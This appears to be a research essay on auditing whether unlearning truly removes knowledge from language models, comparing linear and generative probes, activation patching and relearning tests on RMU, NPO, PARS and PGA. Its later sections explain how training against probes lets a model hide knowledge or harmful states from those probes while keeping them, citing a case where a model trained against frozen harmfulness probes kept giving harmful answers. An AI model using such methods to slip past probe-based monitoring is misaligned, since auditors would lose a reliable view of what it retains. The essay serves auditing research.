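The RMU row is still a good counterexample, and it also applies to trained probes. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned the Zephyr weights that Li and colleagues released, and Gandikota and colleagues got low probe scores on the same weights. So linear probes score near chance on at least one model that regains nearly all its lost accuracy after very little training.

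### Activations and weights

A probe receives only the activations that a model produces on one kind of prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can bring back any knowledge they still hold, even if the model never retrieves it on the auditor's prompts. Deeb and Roger write that linear probes may recover what is in the activations but are "not powerful enough to detect information present in the weights". Their example is RMU, which produces models that resist probes but not jailbreaks.

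Their definition of removal, under which the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ have no mutual information with the answer $Y$, makes the limit precise. For a fixed prompt $x$, the hidden state $h_x$ is a function of the weights, and processing can't add information, so

$$I(h_x;Y) \le I(U(\theta);Y)$$

If a probe finds the answer in the unlearned model's hidden states and a probe on a retain-only model doesn't, the hidden states contain information about the forgotten data, and so do the weights. When the hidden states for a prompt contain none, the weights can still contain any amount. A chance score on one prompt, or on a thousand, therefore doesn't establish removal.

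Fine-tuning a model on independent facts and then testing it is also a computation on the weights. The accuracy this recovers is another lower bound on the information in the weights, except in contrived cases where the fine-tuning data act as a key. Neither lower bound limits the other, so the probe and the relearning test may rank models differently.

### How RMU keeps a fact out of the hidden states

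With RMU, a probe can score at chance even though the model retains the knowledge. Łucki and colleagues describe RMU as very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous term appears in the prompt, RMU distorts the hidden states of all the tokens that follow. The probe usually reads the hidden state at the colon after "Answer", which follows the whole question, so any hazardous term in the question distorts what the probe reads.

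Later layers then receive input they can't use. A simplified MLP shows why this can erase a fact from the hidden states without touching the weights that store it:

$$f(h) = \sum_i \max(0,\; k_i\cdot h - t_i)\; v_i$$

Unit $i$ responds to the pattern $k_i$, for instance a mention of a particular virus. If the match $k_i\cdot h$ with the hidden state $h$ exceeds the threshold $t_i$, the unit adds the vector $v_i$, which holds the fact. Suppose $k_i\cdot h = 3$ and $t_i = 2$, so the unit adds $v_i$ at strength 1. If unlearning adds noise that lowers the match by 4, then $3-4-2=-3$ and the unit adds nothing. No probe of any kind can detect this unit's fact in the hidden state, because the unit never added it.

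If fine-tuning halves the noise, the result is $3-2-2=-1$ and the unit still adds nothing. If it removes 90% of the noise, the result is $3-0.4-2=0.6$ and most of the fact is back. A probe would give the same reading at full noise, at half noise and on a model whose $v_i$ had been deleted, so it can't measure how close a silent unit is to its threshold.

This is an illustration, but there is related evidence for other methods. *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) unlearned well-known concepts from Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B with DPO and GradDiff, then restored activations or weights piece by piece to see which brought the knowledge back. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* summarises the result as a change to the MLP coefficients in the final layers (the $\max$ term above) that left the value vectors $v_i$ intact.

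The best evidence that knowledge remains in a model after RMU comes from an experiment that did not change the weights. Łucki and colleagues removed one direction per layer from the activations while the model ran. The RMU model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's, and its MMLU accuracy stayed at 57.3%. They removed the same directions for every question, so this could not have supplied the answer to each one. The NPO model reached only 45.1% and the DPO model 50.7%, which suggests that the changes those methods make are more spread out. In another test, setting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights to zero, which is unlikely to have added knowledge of virology, raised its accuracy to 54.0%.

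Projecting a direction out of saved hidden states is a useful check when noise covers a signal that the model has already computed, but it can't uncover a fact that the later layers never wrote. Removing the direction during the run is different because it can change what those layers compute. An auditor could train a probe on hidden states from the altered run, but by then the model's own answers would show that the knowledge is there.

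### Facts stored in a form that a linear probe misses

A probe may also score low because the model stores the fact but does not encode it linearly at the probed token. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, deliberately produced this condition. They trained small language models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. When each person had one biography and the sentences followed a fixed order, the models predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when reciting the text.

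A nearly linear probe applied before any of the attributes had appeared identified the employer only about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. At the token just before the employer's name, the probe's accuracy was almost 100%. The model had associated the employer with the preceding text of the biography instead of with the person.

Fine-tuning results cast doubt on this account of unlearned models. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half, a design close to Retraining on T.

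| Biographies in pretraining | Probe for the employer, before any attribute (%) | Answers correct after fine-tuning, all attributes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed sentence order | 2 | 9.7 |
| One wording, one random order | 21 | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 6 | 41 |
| One wording, five random orders | 97 | 70 |
| Five wordings, random orders | 99.9 | 96.6 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is +0.7, based on only five of Allen-Zhu and Li's settings. The probe column covers one attribute while the last column averages six, but the two agree well at the extremes. Where the probe failed most clearly, fine-tuning failed too, even with many fine-tuning settings and a larger model. RMU, however, combines a low probe score with fast recovery, so this kind of storage doesn't explain why its knowledge returns.

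A model of this kind can also recite the employer if the prompt supplies the start of the biography. An auditor who tests with probes and fine-tuning but not with prompts would miss a fact that anyone with the source document could extract.

### Changes along the directions that relearning restores first

Xiao and colleagues attribute fast recovery to the directions in which unlearning moves a model's activations. They applied principal component analysis to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text. This method ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them, from most (*dominant components*) to least (*minor components*). Unlearning moved the activations mostly along dominant components and left minor ones nearly unchanged. Relearning then reversed the changes along dominant components, often by more than 90%.

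Under a linear approximation of training, the share of the change along component $k$ that relearning reverses after $T_r$ steps is

$$\text{reversed}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 99% of the change along the larger one, it has reversed only about 4.5% along the smaller one. An unlearning method that works through dominant directions is therefore changing the model in the way that is quickest to undo.

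Xiao and colleagues tested whether dominant directions matter specifically by removing the same number of dominant, middle-ranked or random directions from one method's unlearning loss. On cybersecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 31.6% with dominant directions removed, 36.9% with middle-ranked ones and 37.6% with random ones. On biology questions, the figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. A single run can't establish differences that small, because a test set of at most 157 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

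Removing dominant components from the loss, without other changes to RMU, lowered accuracy after relearning only from 49.8% to 48.7% on biology and from 54.6% to 53.9% on cybersecurity. The large improvements came from combining this with an older technique that filters dominant components out of the weight updates. On the dates of historical events, removing them from the loss did help by itself, lowering accuracy from 64.3% to 54.9%. Dominant components are probably part of the reason for fast relearning, but removing them from the loss doesn't fully prevent it.

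The account is also better at explaining fast recovery than low probe scores. If unlearning leaves the minor components alone, whatever they encode about individual facts should still be available to a refitted probe. It might miss this information because of regularisation. In the simplest case, a linear regression with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the fit shrinks the contribution of component $k$ by the factor

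$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sigma_k^2+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a component of variance 0.01 keeps about 1% of its weight. Standardising each of the 4,096 features doesn't fix this, because some combinations of them can still vary very little. Rescaling the principal components would fix it, but would also amplify noise when there are only a few hundred questions. That this happens in unlearned models is a guess, and comparing probes with and without the rescaling would test it.

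### Generative probes

A stronger readout might find what a linear probe misses. Reisizadeh and colleagues motivate their readout with the theorem that separates leakage at the output from information in the hidden state. The proof splits the hidden state into a part along the direction $v$ and everything else. Changing the sensitive answer from $s$ to $s'$ shifts the logits by $(\mu_s-\mu_{s'})Wv$. The softmax cancels the part of this shift that all tokens share, leaving at most $\varepsilon\lvert\mu_s-\mu_{s'}\rvert$ for any token. The divergence between the two output distributions is then at most half the square of that limit, which bounds the leakage at the output by $\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$. For the information in the hidden state, they keep only the coordinate along $v$ and use a standard inequality for the entropy of a sum.

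If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\mu_S$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.25, then the output leaks at most 0.0001 nats, while the hidden state holds at least $\tfrac12\log 5 \approx 0.8$ nats (1.2 bits).

The assumptions fit factual questions badly, for three separate reasons:

- The lower bound requires $\mu_S$ to vary continuously. If the answer is one of four options, $\mu_S$ takes at most four values, its entropy power is zero, and the bound says only that the information is at least zero.
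- The upper bound measures leakage given the context. If the question determines the correct answer, that quantity is zero for every model, even one that prints the answer.
- The noise has to be independent of the context and the answer, but the network computes the hidden state from the context without any randomness. The noise is then a function of those same two things and can't be independent of them unless it is constant.

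The simple algebra of silent directions still holds despite these objections. For an audit of factual knowledge, the theorem adds little to this algebra, so the case for a stronger readout depends on the experiments.

Reisizadeh and colleagues train a *generative probe* for each layer, which is a copy of the model's output matrix trained to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. They train it on 80% of the forget set's question-answer pairs and test it on the other 20%. Before training, the probe is the same as the logit lens. Asked the year of a party in the news articles of MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, a Llama-2-7B model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, while the probe at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005.

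Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, these probes generally recovered more knowledge from the hidden states than appeared in the models' answers. On WMDP, RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy (31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO), but the generative probes recovered substantially more from it than from the other two. The probes would therefore predict that RMU is among the methods more vulnerable to knowledge recovery, which matches the fine-tuning results.

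Reisizadeh and colleagues' results on TOFU models support the same conclusion. They retrained each model on a small part of the forget set and measured how often its answers implied the correct one.

| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B | Before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 17.4 | 26.4 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| NPO | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| GradDiff | 22.4 | 31.9 |

The original model scored 26.7. The RMU model regained nearly all of its lost score, and the NPO model regained very little. The GradDiff model ended above the original, so the relearning data must have taught it some answers or improved it in other ways. Four methods are too few for a useful correlation with probe scores, but repeating the procedure on a few dozen models would give one.

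It is hard to tell how much a generative probe learns from its own training data. A probe the size of Llama-3.2-1B's output matrix (128,256 × 2,048) has about 263 million weights, while 80% of TOFU's 400 forget questions provides only 320 training pairs. The 400 questions cover 20 authors, so unless the split is by author, about 16 of each author's questions fall in the training set, and the probe can use those answers to help answer the rest. Stopping training early limits memorisation but doesn't prevent this.

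The probe's starting point gives a partial check, because the probe did not learn whatever the logit lens can already read. The gain from training combines realigning a signal that unlearning had rotated with learning new associations from the 320 pairs. Training the same decoder on a retain-only model's hidden states, with the split by author, would separate these two effects. Until someone reports that comparison, a high score from a generative probe is weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than one from a linear probe, even though the generative probe finds more and may well predict recovery better.

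### The Unlearning Depth Score

Activation patching involves no training, so it avoids the problem that a probe can itself learn. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, by Jaeung Lee, Dohyun Kim and Jaemin Jo, defines the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which uses the original model to read another model's hidden states. The method copies the other model's hidden state at layer $\ell$, at the tokens where the answer should appear, into the original model, then runs the remaining layers as usual.

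The procedure has two stages. With the retain-only model as the source, the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$, shows how much the original model relies on forget-set knowledge present at that layer. With the unlearned model as the source, the drop is $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell$. The score for one question averages the ratio of the two over the layers $K$ where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell$ exceeds 0.05, giving more weight to layers that matter more:

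$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell\;\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_\ell/\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_{\ell\in K}\Delta^{\text{ret}}_\ell}$$

The scale runs opposite to the normalised probe score. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the retain-only model. As a check, Lee, Kim and Jo scored 1-billion-parameter models trained without 10%, 50% or all of the forget set, and got 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000.

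In one of their examples, patching corrects the logit lens. They trained a model with DPO to say "I don't know" and tested the TOFU answer "historical fiction".

| Layer | Logit lens: share erased | Patching: $\Delta^{\text{ret}}$ | Patching: $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$ | Patching: share erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
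| 13 | 1.000 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 0.254 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

The lens gives 0.801 overall, which suggests unlearning has erased most of the fact, but UDS gives 0.209 (0.20 from the five layers in the table alone). In layers 7 to 13, the lens can't decode the hidden states because unlearning has shifted them away from the directions the output matrix uses, but the original model's later layers still process them correctly. At the last layer, no later layers remain, so the two methods agree.

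UDS was also the best of 20 metrics at separating 30 models trained on the forget set from 30 that were not, with an AUROC of 0.971 against 0.927 for the logit lens. A UDS threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

Lee, Kim and Jo go further and call UDS a strong predictor of erasure that survives relearning, which would let developers skip the relearning tests. Their evidence is that a model's UDS barely changes after one epoch of relearning. As with the logit lens, this stability doesn't show that the score predicts recovery, and they don't correlate UDS with the accuracy that models regain.

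Song and colleagues' results support the forecast at the extremes, since the RMU and GradDiff models that patching ranked as deeply unlearned revived almost nothing and the shallow ones revived most of their answers. For the models in between, the only link is indirect. UDS correlates with J-Access at −0.72, and J-Access with excess revival at +0.35. If both figures held on one set of models, the correlation between UDS and revival could still be anywhere from −0.90 to +0.40, since

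$$(-0.72)(0.35) \pm \sqrt{(1-0.72^2)(1-0.35^2)} = -0.25 \pm 0.65$$

UDS also shares the basic limit of probes, because it measures only what the unlearned model computes on the prompt. If RMU's noise stops a layer from writing the fact, the copied hidden state doesn't contain it, and the fact is scored as erased. With each method's best settings on TOFU, RMU scored 0.667 and NPO 0.619, so RMU was slightly more deeply unlearned by this measure. But in Reisizadeh and colleagues' relearning test on the same type of model, RMU recovered far more than NPO. The settings differed, so the contradiction is only suggestive. Both scores also fall below 0.77, so neither model would have passed UDS.

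The evaluation also used only TOFU and 150 unlearned versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The method needs short answers that it can locate in the text, and it needs a retain-only model. Without one, an auditor can average $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$ alone, which ranked the 150 models almost identically to the full method (correlation 0.994) but gives no scale for judging a single model.

### High scores followed by little recovery

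A probe score above the retain-only level can be treated as a prediction that knowledge will return. The RMU cases are *false negatives*, where the score did not exceed that level but the knowledge came back. Probes can also give *false positives*, where the score exceeds that level but little knowledge returns. A false positive can lead a developer to reject a sound model or to keep unlearning until general ability suffers.

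In Łucki and colleagues' table, DPO leaves the most decodable answers but shows less recovery than RMU. The mismatch is much clearer in the invented biographies, where a probe that reads the token just before the employer's name scores almost 100%, but fine-tuning on questions about some people recovers under 10% of the answers about the others. The hidden state holds the fact on that prompt because the prompt contains the rest of the biography. An auditor who probes unlearned models on passages from the forget set, instead of on questions, could likewise overestimate how much knowledge fine-tuning would recover.

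Resistance to training is another likely cause. Deeb and Roger warn that relearning time is a poor measure for methods designed to make fine-tuning slower or harder, such as TAR and RepNoise. A model trained with one of these methods might keep every answer decodable and still regain little within the auditor's budget. The probe would then correctly detect the knowledge but overpredict its recovery, at least until someone found a form of training that the method doesn't resist. Łucki and colleagues note that TAR prevents some fine-tuning attacks and has no effect on others.

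No study seems to have tested for false positives directly, because the test requires models that resist relearning, which were rare until recently. One of Xiao and colleagues' models, which regained less than 4 points on biology after relearning, would be a good candidate. If a probe on it scored well above a retain-only model's probe, the probe's warning would be false for that attack.

How much weight an auditor should give a chance score depends on how often unlearning fails. Suppose, with invented rates, that 90 of 100 unlearned models are fragile, and that probes score at chance on 40% of the fragile models and 90% of the robust ones. Then 36 fragile and 9 robust models score at chance, so a chance score lowers the probability that a model is fragile only from 90% to 80%. Of the 55 models that score above chance, 54 are fragile, so a score above chance makes fragility almost certain.

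## Using a probe score as an unlearning objective

Among the models that Song and colleagues relearned, those with less accessible knowledge tended to recover less. That correlation comes from models that nobody had trained to score low on the audit. If a developer relies on it and adds the audit score to the unlearning loss, training can lower the score until the audit detects nothing while the knowledge stays in the weights.

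### How training can defeat a probe

Suppose a two-class probe scores a hidden state $h$ as $w\cdot h$, and the developer penalises $(w\cdot h)^2$. The gradient of the penalty with respect to the hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial h}(w\cdot h)^2 = 2\,(w\cdot h)\,w$$

which points along $w$ and nowhere else. The penalty puts no pressure on a copy of the answer that lies in another direction. *Refit the Probe* gives a minimal example, a hidden state that contains a yes-or-no answer twice, $h=(y,y)$, and a probe that reads only the first number. Changing $h$ to $(0,y)$ ruins this probe, but a new one can read the answer from the second number.

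This happens in trained networks too. *Refit the Probe* deleted the probe's direction from small models trained on formal tasks, then fitted a new probe at the same layer. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. On a task that required counting open brackets, the deletion reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, so the model depended on that direction, but the answer was still fully decodable without it.

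Earlier work on privacy had the same problem. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) trained a text encoder against an adversary, a classifier trained to predict a demographic attribute from the encoder's output. After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance, but a new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data, reached 56.0%. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) concludes from this work that removal should be claimed only if the adversary still fails after further training with the encoder frozen.

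Refitting matters because it cancels a whole class of evasions. A refitted probe can follow any invertible matrix $A$ applied to the hidden states, not just the rotations discussed earlier. If the frozen probe has weights $G$, a probe with weights $GA^{-1}$ makes exactly the original predictions on $Ah$:

$$(GA^{-1})(Ah) = Gh$$

Apart from the effects of regularisation, a refitted probe therefore does equally well before and after. To lower its score, training has to make the answer harder to decode along every direction. Even then, the result applies only to linear probes at the chosen layer and token.

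Penalising a probe's score may also damage abilities that the developer wanted to keep, because the probe can rely on features other than the intended concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that the probe put some weight on such features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the intended concept.

### Penalising J-Access

Song and colleagues tested the idea directly on TOFU with a method called WD-Train, which adds a penalty on J-Access, their fixed-readout score, to the unlearning loss. They tried penalty weights $\lambda$ of 0, 5 and 10, with three random seeds each. They measured revival as before, along with the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), where 1 means the knowledge is as absent as it is in the retain-only model.

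| Model | J-Access | Revival | UDS | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight 0 | 0.67 | 0.283 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.57 | 0.347 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Penalty weight 10 | 0.55 | 0.387 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| GradDiff, deep setting | 0.09 | 0.025 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| RMU, deep setting | 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.99 | – |
| GradDiff, shallow setting | 0.62 | 0.800 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| RMU, shallow setting | 0.59 | 0.695 | 0.17 | – |

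The strongest penalty lowered J-Access by 0.12 but raised revival by 0.104, while UDS barely changed. Between the shallow and deep settings of the two GradDiff models, which had no such penalty, J-Access fell by 0.53 and revival by 0.775. If the same slope held, the penalty should have lowered revival by about 0.18.

Song and colleagues conclude that the penalty hides knowledge from the audit without deleting it. The flat UDS and the higher revival show that the penalty failed to delete more of the knowledge, but the claim that it hides knowledge is an inference, because the experiment doesn't show where the knowledge went.

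Some of the extra revival may come from general damage to the model, whose general ability fell from 0.53 to 0.47 as the penalty grew. An answer counts as revived only if it was below half the original level before relearning. A damaged model has more answers below that threshold, and ordinary fine-tuning could raise some of them back above it.

The penalty was also not very effective at lowering J-Access. At $\lambda=10$, J-Access was still 0.55, far above the level of a retain-only model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training reduced the score to zero.

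### PARS: training against decoders that adapt

Reisizadeh and colleagues use a stronger opponent. Their method, Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), trains the model against decoders of the same kind as their generative probes. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of layers $L_p$. For Llama-2-7B on MUSE-News, the news part of the MUSE benchmark, these are layers 24, 26, 28 and 30. For Llama-3.2-1B on TOFU, they are 8, 10, 12 and 14.
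2. Give each chosen layer $\ell$ its own decoder $\phi^{(\ell)}$. Its loss is the average negative log-probability that it assigns to each next token $x_t$ of a forget text $x$, given the hidden state $R^{(\ell)}_\theta$ of a model with weights $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_p^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\log P_{\phi^{(\ell)}}\!\left(x_t \mid R^{(\ell)}_\theta(x_{<t})\right)\right]$$

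3. Hold the model fixed and find the decoders $\phi^*(\theta)$ that make the sum of these losses, $\mathcal{L}_p$, as small as possible. These decoders extract as much as this type of readout can.
4. Update the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Because of the minus sign, the objective is lower when even the best decoders fail. Ideally, the decoders would be optimal after every update to the model, but that would take a lot of compute, so methods of this kind usually alternate between updating the decoders and updating the model.

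The adapting decoders also limit the penalty. A decoder with a constant term can ignore the hidden state and predict each token from its overall frequency, so the best decoder's loss can't exceed the loss of that guess. Once the hidden states are useless to the decoder, changing them further can't increase the penalty. A frozen decoder's loss has no such limit, and the model could raise it indefinitely just by moving the hidden states.

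One drawback is that the penalty also penalizes representations of ordinary grammar in the forget text, because the decoders predict every token, including "the" and "of". Only the retain term counteracts this.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested recovery by fine-tuning each model for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set. On MUSE-News they report VerbMem, the overlap between the model's continuation of an article and the real text, and KnowMem, which scores short answers about the articles. The original model scored 56.3 on VerbMem and 63.7 on KnowMem. SAM is NPO with an addition meant to resist relearning, and SURE is another baseline.

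| MUSE-News | VerbMem before → after | Gap closed | KnowMem before → after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 74% | 41.3 → 50.1 | 39% |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 70% | 38.7 → 49.5 | 43% |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 73% | 42.3 → 50.1 | 36% |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 47% | 40.1 → 45.3 | 22% |

PARS recovers the least after relearning on both VerbMem and KnowMem. In the study's text, its scores are 61% and 19% below SAM's, respectively, but the scores in the results table give 35% and 10%. I would go by the table.

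The test also mixes recovery with new learning, because the fine-tuning text comes from the forget set that the evaluation covers. The GradDiff model ended with a VerbMem of 73.2, above the original model's 56.3, so the fine-tuning must have taught it some of the text. Fine-tuning a retain-only model the same way would show how much.

PARS loses this advantage on TOFU. Its score rose from 13.0 before relearning to 20.4 after, the same final score as NPO in the earlier comparison. Relearning closed 54% of PARS's gap and 22% of NPO's. PARS did forget more initially, but a score of 13.0 doesn't match the study's claim of "perfect" forgetting.

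A further concern comes from a membership-inference test, which measures how many standard deviations the log-probability of the actual tokens lies from the model's typical log-probabilities. PARS scored −104.6 on the forget set, while the original model and the four baselines scored between −1.8 and −6.3. Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better, but I'd take this one as a sign of severe distortion on forget text. A model never trained on a text would probably not give it a log-probability a hundred standard deviations below typical.

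They trained new decoders on the finished models. At layer 28, NPO's decoder recovered the year of the stag party, while the decoder for PARS answered the same question with "2 Silicon Valley techies". This is only one question, at one of the four layers PARS had trained against, and the new decoder was the same type as those used in training. A linear probe at a layer PARS had not trained against would be a harder test.

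### Probe-geometry alignment

Rupa and Andy penalise much less of the hidden state. They use the probe described earlier, which separates memorised passages, such as the MIT software licence, from paraphrases. For each passage, they fit the probe on the other passages and their paraphrases, then test it on the pair left out. A probe that succeeds therefore can't be relying on the wording of a passage it was trained on.

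They first checked whether existing unlearning methods affect this probe. They applied gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and refusal training to a four-layer transformer with about 810,000 weights, trained to recite one inserted sentence. All except gradient ascent cut the probability of the secret from 1.000 to 0.00012 or less. The probe still scored 1.000 after each of the five methods.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The model contains only one secret, so the memorised class has a single member, and Rupa and Andy acknowledge that the probe's score is saturated by construction. RMU and gradient ascent also badly damaged the model, raising its perplexity from 1.39 to about 400.

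Rupa and Andy got better evidence from a version with nine secrets, in which they trained a copy of the memorising model to imitate a teacher that had never memorised anything. The copy's output nearly matched the teacher's on recall and perplexity, but the probe scored up to 0.922 on the copy and at most 0.661 on the teacher. The teacher serves as the retain-only model here, so the gap can't come from general features of the text.

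Their own method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), fits a probe at each chosen layer $d$ and takes its direction $\hat w_d$, scaled to length 1. With $m_i$ a memorised passage, $c_i$ its control and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of chosen layers, training minimises

$$\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{N|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{A}}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat w_d\cdot\big[h_d(m_i)-h_d(c_i)\big]\Big)^2$$

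where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}$ is the ordinary loss on clean text, the hidden states come from the passage's last token, and $N$ is the number of pairs. On Pythia-70M, a small open model, PGA refits the direction every 25 steps. The penalty constrains one number per layer for each pair and leaves the other dimensions free.

PGA reduced the log-probability of the memorised passages by 3.25 per token and kept 88.6% of the model's general ability, measured by perplexity. Refusal training reduced it by 1.05 and kept 79.4%. Penalising the whole difference between the two hidden states, rather than its projection on $\hat w_d$, reduced general ability far more for each unit of suppression.

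When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at one layer, the log-probability of the memorised passages fell by at most 0.116 per token, so it would be wrong to infer that the direction stores the passages. PGA acts on six layers, which explains some of the difference between its result and theirs, but its training probably changed much more than the quantity it penalised.

New probes on the PGA model still detected the signal. At the deepest layer, a new probe misclassified every held-out passage, so reversing its answers would make them all correct. Rupa and Andy then tried eight types of classifier and, separately, averaged the hidden states over all tokens instead of using the last token's.

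| Pythia-70M, accuracy after reversing below-chance probes | Best of eight classifiers, last token | Logistic regression, averaged tokens, layers 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before PGA | 0.955 | – |
| PGA on the last token | 0.896 | 0.914–0.955 |
| PGA on averaged tokens | – | 0.548–0.568 |

PGA on averaged tokens defeated the linear probe it targeted, but the best non-linear classifier still reached an accuracy of 0.702–0.789 at the targeted layers, and accuracy at the last layer returned to 0.929. On Mistral-7B, accuracy fell to between 0.500 and 0.714 at the five layers PGA trained on but was still 0.881 at a layer it did not train on.

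These accuracies come from only a few passages, and a probe on Pythia-70M must score above the 0.929 given earlier to beat random labels, so differences of a few points mean little. The broad pattern, that the score drops mainly where training targeted it, is easier to believe.

Rupa and Andy ran relearning tests only on the weight edits described earlier, not on any PGA model, so whether PGA slows recovery is unknown.

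### Do PARS and the J-Access result conflict?

| | J-Access penalty | PARS | PGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training attacks | Ranks of concept words under the Jacobian lens | Generative decoders at four layers | One linear direction per layer |
| Does the readout learn during training? | No classifier to train | Yes, the objective uses the best decoder for the current model | Yes, refitted at intervals |
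| New readout afterwards | UDS, a different method, barely changed | Same type of decoder | Eight classifiers and a different token scheme, which mostly succeed |
| Recovery test | Held-out authors; recovery rose | Part of the forget set; recovery fell on MUSE-News, and matched NPO's final score on TOFU | None on PGA models |

The results from PARS and the J-Access penalty seem to conflict, probably because PARS uses a stronger adversary. J-Access measures only information that later layers would turn into particular words. Training can lower it by encoding the knowledge in a form that later layers don't turn into those words, or by making the words rank just below the cutoff. PARS's decoders can follow a signal that moves within the layers they read, so these easy evasions stop working.

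*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) supports this outside unlearning. It trained a Llama 3 8B model with its refusals removed against probes that detect harmful responses. With frozen probes, the probes came to classify the model's hidden states as harmless, but the model kept giving harmful answers. Updating the probes after every training step substantially reduced harmful answers, but a newly trained probe still detected harmfulness about as well as one trained on the starting model.

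*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) likewise found that retrained probes recovered high accuracy. This would be a failure for unlearning, though not for safety training, where a model may need to recognise harm in order to avoid it. The result shows that fine-tuning with an adapting probe can change a model's behaviour while leaving the property decodable.

I find the adversary explanation plausible but unproven. On TOFU, the only benchmark both studies share, PARS gained nothing over NPO after relearning. PGA refits its probe and still leaves the signal readable from other tokens, so refitting alone isn't enough if the probe is too narrow. The recovery tests also differ, since Song and colleagues test recovery on authors left out of the relearning data, whereas PARS's evaluation overlaps with its relearning data.

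A fairly simple experiment would settle the role of adversary strength. One could train PARS with frozen decoders and with adapting ones, relearn both versions on some TOFU authors, and test them on the others, with a retain-only model as the control. If only the adapting version recovers less knowledge than NPO, the strength of the adversary is what matters.

### Auditing a model trained against probes

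If a developer trained a model to lower its score on a probe, an auditor should not treat a low score on that probe as evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the training would lower the score either way. A high score is still evidence that the knowledge remains, since nothing in the training raises it.

With the invented rates used earlier, a chance score lowered the probability that a model is fragile from 90% to 80%. Suppose training against the probe raises the share of chance scores from 40% to 85% among fragile models and from 90% to 95% among robust ones. A chance score then lowers the probability only to 89%, and a score above chance raises it to 96%.

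The auditor should ask which readout, layers and tokens the developer used, freeze the finished model, and train new probes of other types at other layers and tokens. This choice matters because, with PGA, averaging over tokens recovered information that had appeared lost at the last token. The auditor should also run each new probe on a retain-only model for comparison and count reversed scores as signal. If the new probes also fail, the auditor has better evidence about the hidden states, but no one has tested whether probe scores predict recovery in models trained this way. The auditor should therefore base the decision on relearning with held-out facts.

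The same caution applies when a developer uses the probe only to choose among finished models. Suppose the knowledge is equally decodable from 50 versions, and the probe's true accuracy on each is 31%. If the probe is tested on 637 questions and the sampling errors are independent, the lowest of the 50 scores will be about 27% on average. Releasing that version lowers the reported score by about 4 points without removing any knowledge, so the auditor needs new questions as well as a new probe.
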